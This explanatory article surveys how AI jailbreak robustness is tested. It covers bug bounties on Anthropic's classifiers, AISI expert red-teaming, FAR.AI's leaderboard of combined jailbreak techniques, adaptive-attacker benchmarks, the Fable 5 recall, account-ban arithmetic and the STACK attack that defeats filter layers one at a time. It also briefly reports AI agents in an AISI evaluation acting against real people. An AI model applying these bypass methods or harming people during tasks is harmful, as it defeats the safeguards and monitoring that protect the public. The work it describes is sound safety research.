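One bounty report at first appeared to succeed because a fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter detected harmful content. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a weakness in the filters, which is reasonable in a study of filters. But an attacker wouldn't care which part failed, so an expert test should include the surrounding software too.

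The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the bounty asked for a single universal jailbreak, since a partial one would also reveal worrying gaps. The argument for the stricter goal is that building a weapon takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues suppose that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the attacker has only a 0.6% chance of getting detailed answers for all of ten steps. But Willison's objection matters more when the attacker already knows most of the process. An attacker who needs help with only three steps would get detailed answers for all three 22% of the time.

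Bounties are also limited by what they pay for and how much. Sharma and colleagues paid for any answer with half the detail of an unguarded model's, and they acknowledge that testers might have found stronger attacks with more incentive. Payments averaged about $20 per estimated hour and were shared very unevenly. Many professionals could probably earn more elsewhere, and a criminal might value a universal jailbreak at more than the $15,000 maximum.

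### The successor system

Later testing showed that attackers could exploit the separation between the two filters. A filter that reads only the reply can miss harmful content written in a code that the user set up in the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the prompt. It was more robust than the old pair but needed 50% more compute.

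To save compute, they screened conversations with a lightweight filter and sent only suspicious ones to a filter that uses more compute. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity while it writes. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced the numbers used in the calculation. It sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the second stage, where the decision is based on both the probe and a larger filter.

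Cunningham and colleagues ran bounties for jailbreaks of four safeguard designs. They called a jailbreak high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and universal if it got the model to answer all eight.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Of these, universal | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
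| Separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two filters in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The final version had the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks, with one in 198,000 attempts, but it also had the fewest attempts. If its true rate were the same as that of the separate filters, that many attempts would still produce at most one high-risk jailbreak about 12% of the time. If it were the same as that of the two filters in sequence, the chance would be 48%, so the table is almost no evidence that the final version is more robust than that design. There is better evidence that the three newer designs, taken together, are more robust than the separate filters. Testers found 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts on them, less than half the rate for the separate filters,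 although Cunningham and colleagues changed some of the questions and payments during the testing.

The reduction in extra computing is much clearer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a January 2026 summary of the work, reports about 1% extra computing, compared with 23.7% for the first practical version. The low refusal rate matters as much, because it means Anthropic did not get the result by blocking many ordinary users.

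Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, and the person who found the one high-risk jailbreak reported spending 30. That figure excludes the time of everyone who failed, so an estimate of the average time per discovery should start from the 1,736 hours.

According to a footnote in the paper, nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two filters in sequence, but experts working outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak therefore doesn't prove that none exists. Cunningham and colleagues report no such discovery for the final version. In February 2026, however, AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against what it called the best-defended systems. Automation makes hours of human testing harder to interpret, since a program can search unattended for the cost of the computing.

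### AISI's record

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Xander Davies (2025) said the team had broken every model it had tested. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published the same month, confirms that the team found a universal jailbreak for every system. But the effort required had risen sharply. AISI's experts needed about 10 minutes to get one model to help with biological misuse, and more than 7 hours for another released six months later.

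These are single measurements, so luck might account for some of the gap. If we assume for simplicity that experts are equally likely to succeed in any minute, two equally robust models would produce a gap this large in the newer one's favour about one time in 43. The improvement is therefore probably real, but the 40-fold figure is very rough. The experts also broke the first model with a jailbreak that was already public, but had to invent one for the second. Some of the gap arises because the first model's time doesn't include the work somebody else had already done to develop that jailbreak.

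Davies called time "a pretty rough metric". He attributed the progress to companies' investment in safeguards rather than to more intelligent models. In a contest that AISI ran with Gray Swan, differences in the models' scores on a science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack ($R^2 = 0.097$). That figure comes from attacks on AI agents, so it doesn't directly explain the times that AISI's experts recorded.

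Another of Davies's comparisons is more persuasive. AISI needed about 5 hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests to the same model. The company had put extra filters around biology. The model's intelligence cannot explain the difference, because it was the same in both cases. The gap also helps explain why jailbreaking can look easy on social media but hard in a company's own report, since the two may involve different requests.

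Safeguards are least effective when users can download the model. Users can then switch off any separate filters and easily undo the model's training to refuse, and the developer cannot fix copies it no longer controls. AISI found that these open-weight models took about as little time to break as the worst-defended closed models.

The rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours does not continue in the results published in 2026. AISI took six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5, and Penligent, a security company, reports that AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched. But these results concern hacking, while the earlier times concern biology, so they do not show that progress has stopped. Safeguards against hacking may be harder to build because so many legitimate programmers ask similar questions. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra is much more resistant to jailbreaks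 than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing its own tests and jailbreak testing by outsiders.

AISI's newest published test, from December 2026, measured what models can do with their safeguards switched off, so it did not test the safeguards themselves. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. The network had no human defenders. The result still matters for safeguards, because a jailbreak that takes six hours to find is more dangerous on a model that can do this than on one that can't. Safeguards therefore have to improve just to keep the risk constant.

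### Who tests, and who reports

Few organisations can run these tests, and those that can have problems of their own. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October. The pause was not specifically about safeguard testing, but it left developers with one fewer place to send their most dangerous models.

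Testers may also have only days or weeks before a launch, while attackers have as long as the model stays available. If Anthropic had ended its public challenge after five days, it would have reported a clean result.

The developer also usually controls what the public learns. Anthropic chose the questions for its bounties, paid the testers, decided which jailbreaks counted and wrote up the results. It did publish several unflattering details, including the 44% refusal rate and, in a footnote, the universal jailbreaks found outside the bounty. But its 2026 summary says that a "bug bounty program" had found one universal jailbreak in the original system. That matches the public challenge, while the invited bounty found none. A reader who saw only the summary would not know that there had been two contests with different results.

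AISI is independent of the companies but works with them voluntarily, and it says its trends report is not meant to compare particular models or developers. A customer can therefore learn from the report that one leading system held out more than 40 times as long as another, but not which system it was.

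## Can a benchmark include an attacker who adapts?

Expert tests are slow and expensive, and the public often can't find out which models did well. A benchmark is cheap to repeat and gives comparable scores for named models, so several teams have tried to build a better attacker into one. One team combined known tricks into a very large set of attacks, and another used an attacker model that learned during the test. The results are much more informative than a model's score on a fixed list of plain requests, but they still measure only how well a model resists the attackers in the test.

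### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, launched a public ranking of safeguards in July 2026. For the ranking, described in *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request by themselves. In one, the attacker shows the model an excerpt from an invented technical manual and asks it to fill in the gaps. The other 44 strengthen or disguise the request, for instance by giving the model a persona, encoding the text, or sending a scripted request for more detail after the first answer.

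The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations on each model. A program picked 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer wrote the other 500 using the techniques that tend to work.

The team first tried each combination on eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If it worked on at least half of a domain's requests, the team tried it on 24 more, and if it passed again, on the domain's full set of 72. The team called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in any one domain.

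| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 written by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

That makes 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although many share ingredients and so probably exploit the same weaknesses. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. But the expert did best in the same domains as the random search, and Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise mainly improved attacks on weaknesses that the random search had already found.

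By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations is compatible with up to 0.3% of all combinations being universal. With 100 million combinations, that could be 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

Marking errors also made the models look safer. People on FAR.AI's team checked 600 of the automated judge's verdicts and found that it had missed 24% of real successes overall and 33% in biology. If it missed a third of every biology jailbreak's successes, even a jailbreak that always worked would score only 67% and would not count as universal. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, because ten of the expert's combinations did pass in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, they may help explain why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for biology on any of the four models in the table. Timm and colleagues think the judge's errors do not change the models'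 ranking.

### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 and $278 are simple averages, the cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also made a second estimate, for a thrifty attacker who needs only one. This attacker tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the survivors on about 100 requests. The expected cost is roughly

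$$\text{price per attempt}\times\text{attempts per combination}\times\text{combinations tried}.$$

The estimate rises if the successful combinations are near-copies of one another, because ten versions of one trick are harder to find by chance than ten different tricks.

The estimated cost of breaking a model depends heavily on how it is calculated. For cyber requests to Grok 4.5, FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24, apparently a simple average. The second method gives $206, or $954 if the attacker skips the quick screen of eight requests. Grok 4.5 is the cheapest model to break by either method, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the figures are better for ranking models than for predicting what an attacker would spend. They also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

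The $14,200 figure comes from the second method, so comparing it with $58 exaggerates the gap somewhat. It is also the same for every model and domain in which FAR.AI found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5, so it reflects the size of the search more than the strength of any one model. If at most three combinations in 1,000 are universal, an attacker who picks at random should expect to try at least 330 or so, which FAR.AI estimates would cost $14,200. An attacker who learns from the model's replies might pay much less.

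But the estimates cover only the price of using the model, not the risk of getting caught. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* explains that filters check output as the model writes it, that a larger model may review a suspicious conversation, and that flagged activity can trigger a review of the user's account. Someone who sent thousands of requests about nerve agents would probably lose some accounts.

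### Two tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched. Penligent, summarising the account in OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI developed some of them within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model used tools to find vulnerabilities and write programs to exploit them. They also did not seem to lower the model's scores on public hacking benchmarks.

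OpenAI says in the system card that it also spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one processor for about 80 years. The company fixed the specific attacks AISI reported before release, according to Penligent, but AISI expected further red teaming to uncover similar ones.

The two tests used very different attackers. Timm and colleagues' leaderboard includes many attacks but no adaptive ones, which they call dynamic, because running one for every combination and request would have taken too many resources. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress.

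FAR.AI also gave the models an easier setting to defend. It sent each attack as a single chat message, sometimes with scripted follow-ups, and gave the model no tools. It tested the released version of GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-July, after OpenAI had fixed the attacks AISI reported.

Nobody has published enough to show how much each difference mattered. The fixes cannot be the whole explanation if AISI was right that similar jailbreaks remained. The same thing happened with the previous model, GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it, but AISI's experts found one in six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that this jailbreak also worked when the model acted as an agent over several turns.

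Both results can therefore be true. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted a wide range of ready-made attacks, hundreds of which broke Grok 4.5, but skilled people working on it directly still broke it. The leaderboard can help a company choose between the two models, but a company that wanted to know whether a determined expert could misuse GPT-5.6 Sol would need AISI's result.

### A live attacker inside the test

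A benchmark can also generate its attacks during the test. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) built one in which an attacker model has up to 15 rounds to defeat a defender model in each of 21 scenarios. In one scenario the defender has to keep a password secret, and in another, judge an academic paper. After each round, the attacker sees the defender's reply and whether the attack worked, then writes a new attack. The defender begins every round with no memory of earlier rounds, as a chatbot would if someone kept opening new conversations.

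Jain and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each play both attacker and defender, in 945 battles altogether. Attackers succeeded in the first round in 0% of battles against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini, but within 15 rounds they had succeeded in 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% respectively. The rates were still rising when the test stopped.

The team ran a control that many studies of adaptive attacks lack, to separate learning from repetition. On three scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 battles. Attackers with the same 15 attempts but no record of earlier ones won none, so success in these scenarios depended on learning.

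Jain and colleagues also replayed the winning attacks, which worked in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten but in only 12% against the other two. A list of attacks collected from one model may be a poor test of another. The transfer rate depended on the direction, however. Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those developed against Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

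The overall rates hid large differences between scenarios. In a follow-up with 60 battles per defender, attackers got the password from Opus 30 times and from Gemini three times. But when they tried to influence the decision on a paper, they fooled Gemini 26 times and never fooled Opus. A company that wants a model to guard passwords should care about the password result, even though attackers succeeded least often against Opus overall.

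Attack success rates also depended on the setting. When defenders could remember earlier rounds, attackers' success rate on three scenarios fell from 57% to 31%. In a separate competition, every team used the same small model, but the attack success rate varied by 26.5 percentage points depending on the software a team had written around the defender.

A score from this kind of test therefore describes a particular attacker and budget as well as the defender. Let $R(d,a,n)$ be the rate at which attacker $a$ defeats defender $d$ within $n$ rounds. If $T$ is the set of attackers in the benchmark and $A$ is the set of all attackers who might turn up, then

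$$\max_{a\in T}R(d,a,n)\ \le\ \max_{a\in A}R(d,a,n).$$

Adding attackers to $T$ can bring the left side closer to the right, but the benchmark cannot measure the remaining gap. For each defender, the three attacker models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct winning attacks as the best one did alone, although they also had three times as many battles. Some attackers may also have performed below their ability because their developers had trained them to refuse harmful work. Most pairings had only five battles per scenario, so the small difference between Opus and GPT-5.4 could easily be due to chance.

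### Counting the cost of an attack

Suppose one model writes a defamatory article when first asked, and another refuses nine times before giving in. A test that allows ten attempts will record a successful attack on both. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Risk Under Pressure* to argue that testers should measure how much work an attack requires. Cryptographers already do this when they describe a cipher by its work factor, the amount of computing needed to break it.

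They count the calculations made by the target model, by any attacker model and by the judge. Their main measure is the average amount of computing spent by the time half of the requests have succeeded:

$$C_{0.5}=\min_n\{\bar C(n): R(n)\ge 0.5\},$$

where $R(n)$ is the share of requests on which the attack has worked within $n$ attempts and $\bar C(n)$ is the average computing used by then.

The table gives some of their results on HarmBench, in trillions of calculations. The template attack wraps the request in one of eight stock disguises. The rewriting attack has a second model revise the prompt after each refusal. GCG is the automated search for strings that defeat refusal.

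| Model | Template attack | Rewriting attack | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 21.2 | 31.3 | not reached in ten attempts |
| The same Qwen3 with extra safety training | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

The rewriting attack succeeded within ten attempts on 99% of requests to the smallest model and 97% of requests to the 7-billion-parameter model. But reaching the halfway point took 2.5 times as much computing on the larger model.

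The choice of attack matters even more. Someone who tested only with GCG would conclude that the larger Qwen2.5 was 20 times as hard to break as the smaller one. A real attacker would choose the template attack, which took only 2.8 times as much effort on the larger model. Similarly, the extra safety training increased the effort needed for the easiest attack on Qwen3 by just 16%, and it made GCG more effective.

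None of these amounts of computing would deter anyone, since 24.5 trillion calculations take a modern graphics processor less than a second at full speed. The study covers small models that anyone can download, with at most ten attempts per request. The measure also leaves out human work, including inventing the templates. When an expert spends six hours looking for a jailbreak, the expert's time may cost more than the computing.

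### Why the scores go out of date

Once a benchmark publishes its attacks, developers can train their models against them. Timm and colleagues expected developers to have already done this for well-known jailbreaks, so they rebuilt public techniques instead of copying the exact prompts. They then sent developers the full report to help them fix the weaknesses. This helps users but makes future scores harder to interpret. If Grok does better next year, its developer may have made it generally harder to break, or may only have blocked the 67 techniques.

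The 100 million combinations help because nobody can patch them one at a time, but a developer could still train a model to recognise the components. FAR.AI has held back some attacks and plans to revise the set as new ones appear.

In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) discuss the same problem in tests of how well AI agents can hack or find bugs. Researchers used collections of network attacks from the early 1990s for more than a decade, although these had become obsolete within two years. Tests built from known software flaws age similarly, because developers fix the flaws, people publish explanations of them, and later models train on the explanations. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that familiarity with a test's usual format may alone raise a model's score, and they warn that an agent may attack the test itself.

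Abdelnabi and colleagues think a security benchmark should work like a consumer price index, which tracks the cost of a typical basket of goods. Statisticians update the basket as people's shopping habits change, and testers could similarly replace old tasks with ones based on recent vulnerabilities. But changing the test makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's, so they suggest keeping one set of tasks stable and adding a second set that changes. AI models could write the new tasks cheaply, but they might share blind spots with the models under test.

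Adding new tasks to a benchmark does not update the attacker it uses. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) found that less than $36 of computing improved a hacking agent's performance on a set of hacking puzzles by more than 40%. Repeatedly refining the agent's prompt worked better than running the agent more often. A benchmark that always uses the same agent would miss this improvement.

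### Zero Energy

In late 2026, AISI discovered how hard it is to predict what the next attacker will be able to do. It had predicted that no model released that year would solve Zero Energy, its test set in a simulated company network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke into the network. AISI had spent five months building the test, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

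One of AISI's simulated networks, unlike its earlier ones, had no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. A company that had tested this network only with GPT-5.6 Sol, which always failed, would have got a perfect score, but the next model would have broken in.

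However, AISI had made the test easier than it intended. A mistake in the network's settings let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines on the outside, though they still had no passwords. AISI's prediction was about the harder network it had meant to build, so the mistake may explain part of the surprise. It probably doesn't explain the difference between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably started from the same position.

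Help Net Security lists reasons for caution besides the lack of human defenders and model safeguards. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. In an earlier evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", although "hardened" may not mean the same thing in the two tests.

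AISI regards the results as a minimum, because the models might do more with better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance. The same skills may also soon be available without safeguards. The National Cyber Security Centre expects models that anyone can download to reach a similar level during 2027, since AISI's work suggests that such models lag the leading ones by four to six months.

### Comparisons, regression tests and minimum standards

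A benchmark with an outdated attacker can still compare models fairly well, as long as they all face the same one. FAR.AI's ranking has some independent support. F5's *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 entered the security company's own ranking at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. But rankings can change quickly, and a newer model, Grok 4.7, is third in a later edition, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*.

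Fixed attacks also work well for regression testing, which checks that a new version has not brought back an old fault. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested it against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds and then ran new automated attacks. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* suggests holding back a release if the model has become worse at resisting the most important types of attack. MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, measures a "resilience gap", which is how far a model's share of safe answers falls when testers add publicly known jailbreaks. A fall from 95% to 80% would be a gap of 15 percentage points.

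FAR.AI has turned its test into a minimum standard. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found combination of the listed techniques can reliably get dangerous help from it in the five domains. Developers can meet it with defences that their competitors already use and have described publicly, such as input and output filters and monitors that read the model's reasoning. A model that fails can be broken with methods that other companies already know how to stop, but passing does not show that a model is secure. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard for the AI systems they buy.

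The standard matters most for the weakest models, because someone Claude Fable 5 refuses can try Grok 4.5. Bringing Grok up to the minimum would probably do more to stop that person than making Claude harder to break. It would not stop someone who downloads a model and removes its safeguards, and the leaderboard does not cover those models.

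## Does one successful attack mean that a system is unsafe?

One successful attack does not by itself mean that a system is unsafe. The formula for repeated attempts leaves out what happens after the first success and any consequences of earlier failures for the attacker, but both often matter in real attacks. If a thief opens one hotel room with a copied key card, the seriousness of the break-in depends on what was in the room, whether the card opens other rooms, whether anyone saw the thief, and how soon a locksmith can change the locks. Similarly, the seriousness of a jailbreak depends on how much harm the answers make possible, whether the attacker can use the same trick again, whether the developer notices, and how soon the developer fixes the weakness.

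In June 2026 the US government acted on a report of a single bypass, and one of the most capable models in the world went offline for nearly three weeks. Many security experts thought the government had overreacted.

### The recall of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations for defensive work under Project Glasswing, and released Fable 5 to the public with filters that block most requests related to hacking. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), citing a person close to the company, reports that the US government had helped to test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

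On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic not to give either model to any foreign national without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. But officials had learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They reasoned that if researchers in the US could do it, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The government also seems to have been unhappy with Anthropic's response. *Trump admin says Anthropic's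 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who thought the company's handling of vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust.

Amazon was in an awkward position because it is also Anthropic's largest investor and cloud host. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally took the findings to Lutnick and two other senior officials.

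Anthropic sent the researchers' paper privately to Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty. She describes their method in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 some open-source code with publicly known flaws and some new code in which they had planted flaws. It refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to fix the code. Through several manual steps, they turned its output into scripts that test the repairs. Moussouris regards this as ordinary defensive work, since a programmer who repairs a flaw has to check that the repair holds. She thought she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, so her account is valuable, although Anthropic had chosen her to read it.

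Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as narrow and the flaws found with it as minor and already known. Anthropic argues that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass, and that if recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak became the industry standard, it would halt nearly all new releases.

Most of the outside experts who spoke up agreed. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. It had 126 signatures when SC Media published *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The signatories thought models of this class were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Senator Mark Warner, who favours more scrutiny of AI, told CyberScoop that export limits might sometimes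 be justified, but only under a transparent process with clear rules.

### What the bypass gave an attacker

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published when the government lifted the controls on 30 June, reports the company's own tests. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic tried on this task could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

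These comparisons are strong evidence that the bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have. Stamos made a related point in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), saying that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for all its security bugs. He added that only the Mythos models could turn such findings into fully autonomous attacks.

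A bypass can also be harmless because Anthropic's filters block many requests that are probably innocent, as well as dangerous ones. Anthropic calls this extra zone a safety margin. It works like a fence ten metres back from a cliff, where someone who climbs over is still ten metres from the edge. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only into this margin or slightly beyond, and it placed every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 in that group.

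That may be slightly generous, because a later Anthropic post on what the filters should stop lists exploit development among the high-risk activities, along with breaking into systems and escaping from virtual machines. The one piece of exploit code in Amazon's report therefore seems to be the kind of output that Anthropic meant the filters to stop, even if a weaker model could have written it.

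The government could reply that the bypass mattered as a warning. If Amazon's researchers got this far within three days, a foreign intelligence service might get much further. The value of that warning depends on how often testers find narrow bypasses in models that are otherwise well protected. If testers find a bypass in 95% of weakly protected models and 90% of strongly protected ones, finding one should hardly change anyone's opinion of how well a model is protected. Anthropic claims that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, and the record of expert testing gives little reason to doubt it.

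A universal jailbreak would be a much more serious warning. At the end of June, after thousands of hours of testing, Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5, and FAR.AI's leaderboard showed none either. But an intelligence service may have more skill, time and money than these testers, so the public evidence does not show whether it could find one.

### Getting caught

Anthropic's case for keeping Fable 5 online depended partly on monitoring. The company stores customers' data for 30 days so that staff can look for jailbreaks afterwards and shut them down. Even a failed attempt may therefore have consequences for the attacker.

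Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds and $b$ the chance that a failed attempt gets the account banned. Each attempt ends in success with probability $p$, in a ban with probability $(1-p)b$, or in neither, in which case the attacker simply tries again. The chance of succeeding before a ban is therefore

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)b}.$$

With $p$ at 0.1% and $b$ at 5%, this comes to about 2%. Without bans, the same attacker would eventually succeed, with a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 attempts.

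However, the attacker can open more accounts. With fifty of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-(1-0.0196)^{50}$, or about 63% again, because an account lasts for about 20 attempts on average and fifty accounts therefore give the attacker roughly 1,000 attempts. Bans change how many accounts the attacker uses up, but not how many attempts a success takes. Fifty accounts are easy to get if each needs only an email address, but may be out of reach if each needs a passport check or a company's payment record.

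The table shows how the result changes with the quality of the attack and the strictness of the monitoring. The rates are invented and apply to a case in which the company cannot link one account to another.

| Chance of success per attempt | Success before a ban, 5% ban rate | Accounts for an even chance | Success before a ban, 50% ban rate | Accounts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 35 | 0.2% | 347 |
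| 1% | 17% | 4 | 2% | 35 |
| 10% | 69% | 1 | 18% | 4 |

Monitoring works best against an attacker who has to search for a working attack on the company's own system. Someone who has perfected the attack elsewhere, perhaps on a downloaded model, starts in the bottom row. The company could ban users more readily, but security professionals send many of the same requests as criminals do, and a 50% ban rate would probably remove many of those professionals.

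Monitoring can still help after an attack has succeeded. Suppose a jailbreak works every time and the company catches 5% of its uses. The attacker has a 60% chance of using it ten times without being caught, but only a 0.6% chance of using it a hundred times. Someone who needs a model's help throughout a long break-in is much more likely to be caught than someone who needs one answer.

### Passing the layers one at a time

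Suppose an attack has to get past an input filter, the model's training to refuse, and an output filter. If each layer lets through one attempt in ten, and the layers fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. An attacker who tries blindly will need about 1,000 attempts on average.

That changes if the attacker can tell which layer stopped an attempt. They can then work on the first layer until they find something that passes it, which takes about ten attempts, keep that part, and go on to the second layer and then the third. The total is about 30. For $k$ layers that each pass a fraction $q$ of attempts, the averages are

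$$\frac{1}{q^k}\quad\text{for a blind attacker, and}\quad\frac{k}{q}\quad\text{for one who can pass them in turn.}$$

Three more layers of the same quality would raise the blind attacker's total from 1,000 to a million, but the other attacker's only from 30 to 60. The thief had the same advantage because the combination lock's dials clicked.

Layers also protect less when they share a weakness. If a prompt that passes the first layer has a 50% chance of passing each of the others, one attempt in 40 gets through, even though each layer might do as well as before when tested separately.

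McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, tested whether attackers can defeat layers of defence one at a time. They built a pipeline from open models, with one filter checking the inputs to Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized model, and another checking its outputs. They made the filters strict enough to refuse 15% of harmless requests. This favoured the defence, because most products could not refuse that many. Their test set, ClearHarm, contains requests for especially dangerous help that has no legitimate use. An attack counted as a success only if a judge model gave the answer the highest possible score for harm.

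The strongest ordinary attack the researchers tried rewords a request in up to 40 persuasive ways. Against their best filters, it failed on every request in ClearHarm. They then attacked the same model and filters in stages, developing a way past each component separately and combining the results into one prompt. This succeeded on 71% of the same requests.

The 71% comes from the best of four combinations. Parts that work separately can also interfere with one another. When McKenzie and colleagues removed the filters, the combined prompt did worse than plain rewording because the added material distracted the model.

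The attack also sent enough queries to attract a real service's attention. Its 507 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor are affordable, but the search ran for more than 50,000 rounds and tried its candidates on 16 requests in each, which comes to at least 800,000 queries. A service that banned an account for only one in every 1,000 failed queries could have closed hundreds of accounts before the attack was ready.

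A second version avoided most of this. McKenzie and colleagues developed the attack on a stand-in pipeline, with filters built from a different model, and then used it on the real target. It succeeded on 33% of the requests, with at most 40 queries for each. That figure is probably a little high, because they saved time by checking which candidates worked against the target's separate components, which a complete outsider could not do. The method would fail against filters that read a reply as the model writes it, as Anthropic's do. But the team also found weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking their components separately, so the problem is not confined to small open models.

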